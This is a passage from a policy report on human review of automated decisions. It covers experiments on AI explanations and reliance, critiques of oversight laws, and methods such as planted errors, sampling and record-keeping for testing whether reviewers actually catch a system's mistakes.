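Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each person made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

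The explanations did not make people more accurate than the prediction alone, but they did make people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to slow people down and make it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones, though the researchers call that part of the analysis exploratory.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the task makes a big difference. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages:

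| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing an explanation, either a paragraph by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model, made people more confident but no more accurate. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the review worked.

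The result was very different when another 80 people answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI alone answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the explanation and 48.5% without it.

The likely reason is that a reader can check a logical argument against the question but has no way to test a story about why a student will probably fail. Similarly, a recruiter can check "The applicant has never managed a team" against the applicant's CV, but can't easily check "The applicant's history suggests a lack of commitment."

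Even with the helpful explanations, people missed more than half of the errors. These errors occurred 40% of the time, far more often than in a system most employers would agree to buy. The newest models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, especially if the models' explanations are also more persuasive. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), based on 3,000 human ratings, found that language models' explanations shifted people's judgements even on common-sense questions. People should find those questions easier to judge for themselves than a stranger's credit risk.

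### Reviewers who override too much

Some reviewers often disagree with the system and make decisions worse. Green's clearest examples come from American courts, where judges see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In several places, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people and detained them instead. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

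This evidence comes from real cases, which makes it valuable but harder to interpret. A judge may know something that the score leaves out, such as a recent threat to a witness, so detaining more people than the software recommends is not necessarily wrong. The racial difference is harder to excuse, although defendants with the same score may differ in other ways.

Other public employees have used their discretion well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors, according to an evaluation that Green cites. London police officers, by contrast, trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Reviewers handling real cases have therefore disagreed usefully, disagreed harmfully and trusted too much, and an override rate alone cannot distinguish these outcomes.

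The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, the person or the AI, working alone by 0.23. For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most reviews do, that second gap was 0.27.

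The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with using the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
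| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

People who were good at identifying birds could probably tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, so their overrides did more harm than good. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, though the experiments predate newer language models.

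This is a serious problem for laws that require human review whether or not people do it well. If a lender's model predicts defaults better than its staff do, asking the staff to second-guess every prediction will probably lead to more bad loans and more wrongful refusals.

The experiments mostly test a narrower task than legal review. The person and the AI usually judged the same picture or text, and the person could not phone the applicant. A legal reviewer can also correct a wrong fact in someone's file, which is a different task from predicting more accurately than the model. The results also varied enormously, and researchers chose the tasks, often testing them with online volunteers.

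People and AI can also do well together when they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written medical cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because the human and AI errors tended to cancel out. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first and copies it loses this benefit, because she repeats the AI's mistakes.

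### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green goes further, concluding from the evidence that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world on governments' use of algorithms. They rely on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, but most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. If so, a promise of human review makes a bad system look safe enough to use.

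Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried that the scores might be inaccurate or biased, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about accuracy and bias still apply.

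The second part of the argument is that managers choose the system, set the workload and decide what reviewers can see, but reviewers take the blame because their names are on the decisions. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system misidentified people 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

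Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they assign a person to check it. He does not want them to let the software decide alone.

One reply is that accuracy is only part of the purpose of review. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects human oversight to fairness, meaning accountability and empathy. A claimant who loses her benefit may reasonably want to explain herself to an official who can understand her situation and has to answer for the result. This is a good reason to give her a hearing, but review doesn't meet that need if the official never speaks to her, and the need wouldn't justify keeping a system that is often wrong.

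Legal definitions of human review have improved, but a better definition does not give a reviewer more time, and Green's evidence suggests that people find it very hard to ignore a recommendation they have already seen. Green complained that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. Colorado's law now requires a reviewer to consider primary evidence and forbids defaulting to the system's output. Khan reports that bills on human review have become more detailed, and thinks the stronger ones could offer workers important protection. A California bill, AB 2575, would address the problem of blame directly by protecting healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

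The circularity objection is weaker outside cases like *Loomis*. A benefits officer can use a fraud score to choose which files to open first, then decide from payslips whether anyone owes money. The score affects where the officer looks but isn't evidence against the claimant. This can still be unfair if the score leads officers to check one ethnic group far more often than another, because they will find more mistakes wherever they look harder.

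Green's argument is most persuasive when reviewers see the same data as the system and have to judge whether its prediction is right. It is much less persuasive when an appeal brings in new facts, such as payslips that could disprove a Robodebt demand.

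## Designing a review that can change the outcome, and testing it

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to recommend whose payments to stop. The software makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 500 are wrong. The agency wants its reviewers to find as many of the 500 as possible without reversing too many of the other 9,500.

There is less evidence on how to design a review that can change the outcome than the amount of official guidance suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. The agency should therefore treat its first design as a trial and measure how well it works.

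### Choosing which cases go to a person

Stopping somebody's only income is serious enough to justify having a person read all 10,000 files. When less is at stake, a deployer may have reviewers read only some. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on decisions that people share with software, describes a common method in which the system refers cases to a person. For example, it could refer its 2,000 least certain recommendations. If those contain 300 of the 500 errors, reviewers would see three-fifths of the errors by reading a fifth of the files.

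The other 200 errors are then in cases that nobody reviews, so the agency should also check a random sample of the remaining 8,000 cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food aid programme, supports mixing the two methods. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary reviews raised the number to 25.

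AFSA, which represents American consumer lenders, objects that lenders often decide high-volume credit applications by a documented rule, such as refusing anyone who is bankrupt or has too low a score (AFSA, 2026). This justifies spending less time on bankruptcies, since the reviewer need only check that the applicant really is bankrupt, but it doesn't justify skipping review of low scores, because the score itself may be wrong.

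### Judging before seeing the score

People who see a number first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models a procedure meant to prevent this, in which people reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. The model assumes that anchoring then disappears.

Assessing a case before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee that reviewers will rely on their own judgement. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked in this order, but in their final assessments they gave their own first judgement only slightly more weight than the AI's answer. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

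Having reviewers judge a case before they see the score is still worthwhile because it shows how much the score sways them. The agency can ask the reviewer to record a provisional decision, then reveal the score and ask for a reason if she changes her mind. If reviewers start out disagreeing with 400 recommendations and end up disagreeing with 50, the agency knows it has a problem. Judging first takes longer, since the reviewer cannot use the score to decide which files to skim. When a claimant has asked for a review, the reviewer already knows that the first decision went against him, but the agency can still withhold the score until she has read the evidence.

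### Supplying independent information

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically why giving the reviewer more of the system's own data may not help. If her information largely duplicates the system's and she mistakes the overlap for independent confirmation, the system performs better without her whenever it is more accurate than she is. A payslip the system did not have is therefore more useful to her than more of the data it used.

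Explanations of the output are no substitute either. The data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS, 2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians used software to help choose antidepressants. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation.

The person affected is usually the easiest source of new information. In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that would let people explain what they dispute and attach evidence when they ask for a review. But in one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card because of a low credit score, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended. Nobody has to look at the evidence behind the score. Such a review can find a software fault, but it cannot help a customer whose score doesn't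 reflect their circumstances. Colorado revised the rules before adopting them in November, so deployers should not rely on the draft.

### Setting the time per case

Reviewing 10,000 cases a year takes 2,000 hours at 12 minutes each, a little more than one full-time job, compared with 167 hours, or about a month's work, at one minute each. If staff time costs $40 an hour, the longer reviews cost about $73,000 more a year.

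A reviewer with 12 minutes can read several documents or make a short phone call, while a reviewer with one minute can read little more than a summary. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much extra checking helps, though its reviewer was an AI model looking for wrong figures in financial briefs. The model caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up in the companies' accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The percentages would be different for people, but they also need to open a document to check a figure against it.

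Twelve minutes should be an average, not a limit. The agency could spend five minutes on each of 8,000 simple cases and 40 minutes on each of 2,000 difficult ones and still use 2,000 hours in total. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during reviews. Managers should also drop any targets that reward speed. Many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without a proper review, which EDPS attributes partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

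### Giving reviewers authority

The reviewer should be able to reverse a recommendation herself, with no more effort than it takes to approve one. Written authority to do so is not enough, since EDPS reports that local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Colorado's August draft says senior managers must not steer the reviewer's decision and the employer must protect her from retaliation.

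Reviewers also need a way to deal with faults that affect many people. The EDPS checklist recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets reviewers who suspect such a fault halt the whole system without fear of punishment. With that power, Michigan's staff could have stopped the false fraud findings instead of correcting them one by one.

### Written reasons and appeals

The reviewer should give a written reason whether she agrees or disagrees with the system, because agreeing would be quicker if only disagreement required one. A sentence is enough if it names the evidence, such as "His March payslip shows that he left this job before the claim began." Under Colorado's draft, reasons must be specific to the evidence, and restating the system's general logic is not enough. A reason is too general if it would fit somebody else's file equally well, as "The evidence supports the recommendation"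 would fit all 10,000 files.

A claimant who still disagrees should be able to appeal to a person who did not make the decision and does not work under whoever did. Colorado's draft would require this where feasible, and would suspend the decision during the review where possible. The suspension matters a great deal for benefits, because a claimant could be evicted while waiting, and winning the appeal would not undo that.

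California generally requires businesses to offer either an appeal to a person or a chance to opt out of the automated decision beforehand, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. An opt-out suits people who can foresee a problem, such as applicants with unusual work histories. Most people discover a mistake only after it has happened, so an appeal will usually help more of them.

For the most serious decisions, the EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person check the case independently. Two reviewers at 12 minutes each would need 4,000 hours for all 10,000 cases, so the agency might reserve the second review for accusations of fraud.

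### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 40% of the 500 wrong recommendations, or 200, but wrongly reverse 3% of the 9,500 correct ones, or 285. The total number of errors rises from 500 to 585, because 300 of the original errors remain and the reviewers have added 285. Their override rate of 4.85% (485 of 10,000) still looks healthy, because it shows that they are not approving everything.

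Other teams could have the same override rate and get very different results:

| Team | Errors caught | Correct recommendations reversed | Override rate | Errors after review | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's reviewers | 200 | 285 | 4.85% | 585 | 1.6 |
| Skilled reviewers | 400 | 85 | 4.85% | 185 | 3.2 |
| People who override at random | 24 | 461 | 4.85% | 937 | 0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell real signals from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI's work. The formula is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the share of errors caught, F is the share of correct recommendations reversed, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. For the agency's reviewers, the positions are −0.25 and −1.88, so d′ is about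 1.6. If a reviewer only becomes more suspicious, both H and F rise, and in this model her d′ stays the same unless she also gets better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

Colorado's August draft says that a full reversal of the original decision indicates a meaningful review. That standard would count 485 reversals as meaningful reviews even though the people who made them override at random.

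The agency's review can do more good than harm even if it increases total errors, because the two kinds of error harm different people. The review preserved benefits for 200 people who would have wrongly lost them, but let 285 others keep money they were not entitled to. If wrongly stopping payments does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as wrongly continuing them (285 divided by 200), the review is worthwhile before counting its cost. Wrongly stopping payments seems likely to do that much more harm when they are someone's only income and overpayments are small.

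A lender would reach the opposite conclusion. If it earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,400 on a default, approving 200 people who repay and 285 who default costs it more than $1.4 million. The borrowers who default also suffer.

The EU AI Act warns about automation bias but does not mention the opposite mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this omission could encourage developers to design systems that people override too often, though too many overrides may suit the law's purpose better than too few. An agency should decide which errors matter most before it sees the results, because otherwise it can weight them to make any review look successful.

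### Planting errors

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them cases with known mistakes. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for scientific work that an agency could adapt:

1. Take a closed case and settle the right answer independently.
2. Keep a verified copy and introduce one known error into another.
3. Give the altered case to some reviewers with ordinary instructions, and to others with a warning to look for mistakes.
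4. Record what they could see and how long they took.

If reviewers catch the error in an altered file only after a warning, they have the skill but do not normally use it. If they miss it even after the warning, they may lack training or the right documents. The agency should mix the altered files with everyday work, remove the original claimant's name and make sure the result cannot affect anyone's benefits.

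Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. People may be better at noticing omissions, but they could still easily overlook a missing payslip. Litvak did not measure false alarms or know how closely the planted errors resembled real ones, and an agency's test can have the same weaknesses.

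A test that counts only the errors caught rewards reviewers for being suspicious of everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends also including true but surprising statements. The agency could include a correct recommendation that looks wrong, such as stopping benefits for a man who has no wages but has just inherited a large sum.

Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 26% and 54%. That is precise enough to show that reviewers miss many errors, but not to rank individual reviewers who saw five planted errors each. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 33% to 47%.

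False alarms are even harder to measure this way. If reviewers wrongly reverse three of 100 correct recommendations, the true rate could easily be between 1% and 8%. Across 9,500 cases, that would mean between 95 and 760 new errors.

### Checking real decisions

To measure false alarms, the agency can ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of real cases again without seeing the first result. It should sample overridden and upheld recommendations separately. Of the 485 recommendations that the agency's reviewers overrode, 285 were correct, so a sample of 100 overrides would contain about 59 mistakes, while 100 upheld recommendations would contain only about three. An agency that checked only upheld recommendations would miss most of the harm its reviewers do.

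The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, which here means 1,000 cases and another 200 hours. *AI, Meet Human* notes that people who oversee AI often disagree about the right answer, so the second decision may also be wrong. A third person should settle cases where the two decisions differ.

Appeals provide further evidence, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 150 of 500 appeals succeed, that does not mean 30% of all decisions were wrong. The success rate is also weak evidence about claimants who never understood the letter. Changes in the rate over time are more informative. If it doubles after a software update, the agency should find out why.

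Review times can expose a sham but cannot prove that a review was good, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is more useful. When she misses a planted error in a payslip, the log shows whether she never opened the payslip or opened it and misjudged it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats detecting information and interpreting it as separate parts of the task. The reviewer may need more time if she didn't open the payslip, or training if she misread it.

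### Records that show what happened

These tests depend on records, which many organisations do not keep. Staney recalls that in 20 years in recruitment, nobody seems to have asked recruiters to show how they reached a decision, although employers tracked how fast they worked. Colorado's August draft lists records that a deployer would have to keep for each review:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
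- when the review took place
- the evidence available, including anything the person sent in
- the reviewer's access to the system's limitations, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output, and a written justification

The list should also include the documents the reviewer opened, because available evidence can go unread. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, similarly recommends keeping records of what reviewers considered.

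A claimant should be able to get the records about his own case, including the evidence the reviewer read and the reason she gave. He may not need her name, but he needs to know whether she could have reversed the decision. If the reason doesn't account for the payslip he sent, he has a clear ground for appeal.

A regulator needs records that cover many cases, so it should ask for the results of planted-error tests, the samples of cases that staff decided again, appeal outcomes, workloads and any targets managers set. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO also expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and to be able to reopen decisions, for example if one reviewer turns out to have handled cases badly. In Colorado, according to IRMI, a deployer's records may include version numbers and change logs for the system, which would let a regulator link a sudden rise in errors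 to a particular update.

Logging every click also means monitoring the reviewers closely. Managers could use the data to punish slow reviewers, which would encourage the rushed approvals that the logs are meant to detect. The agency can reduce this risk by reserving the detailed logs for audits and complaints and giving managers only team averages.

### Alternatives to case-by-case review

Testing a system before use can prevent errors that reviewers would otherwise have to find one at a time. The Australian government could have tried Robodebt's averaging method on 50 people with irregular incomes and found the flaw within days. EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. EDPS concludes in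 its checklist that an organisation should not deploy a system that still needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

California's privacy rules partly treat a good system as a replacement for review. Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but a tool that works well on average may still reject someone because of a gap it has no information about.

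An outcome audit examines the results of many real decisions and can reveal, for example, that a system refuses one ethnic group far more often than another. Wrongful refusals are harder to find because nobody sees what a refused person would have done. A lender can test for them by approving a few applicants at random from those it would otherwise refuse. If it approves 100 applicants who each have a 12% risk of default, and each default loses $1,000, it should expect to lose $12,000. That could be a reasonable price for finding out whether its cut-off is right.

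Some uses of automated systems are too intrusive or unreliable for human review to make them acceptable. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under a ban, workers do not have to prove that a mood score is wrong. But a ban also rules out any future version that works well, so it suits uses with serious risks and little likely benefit.

When the same fault affects thousands of people, a collective challenge makes much more sense than thousands of separate appeals. It can also help people who didn't know they had a claim. But lawsuits are slow, and somebody first has to notice the pattern. Published audits would make it much easier to notice.

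None of these alternatives can establish that a particular payslip belongs to somebody else, so disputes like that still need individual review.

### Whether real review removes the savings

Businesses often object that proper review would cancel the savings that led them to automate. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost, and calls several of them operationally infeasible. The first criticism is fair, but the lack of an analysis doesn't show that the cost is high.

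The staff time needed for review depends mainly on how many decisions need it. Suppose the benefits agency considers 50,000 claims a year, and staff used to spend 30 minutes on each, or 25,000 hours a year. The software now approves 40,000 without a review and recommends refusing the other 10,000. If staff spend 12 minutes on each recommended refusal, the agency still saves 92% of the original hours. One-minute reviews would raise the saving to just over 99%, so real review uses up only a small part of the time saved.

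The objection is much stronger when the software handles only difficult cases. If staff used to decide the 10,000 cases in 15 minutes each, a 12-minute review saves only a fifth of their time, and the software may cost more than that time is worth. The agency should then use the system only if it makes decisions more accurate or fairer. If it does neither, the agency could save money only by leaving claimants to find the mistakes and get them corrected.

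Reviewing every decision can also waste time when the system is accurate and the reviewer has nothing new to look at. The agency could spend the same 2,000 hours on one-hour hearings for up to 2,000 people who ask for one before their payments stop, where they could bring payslips and explain what happened. But people who don't understand the notice or are afraid to object would get no review, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of their cases.
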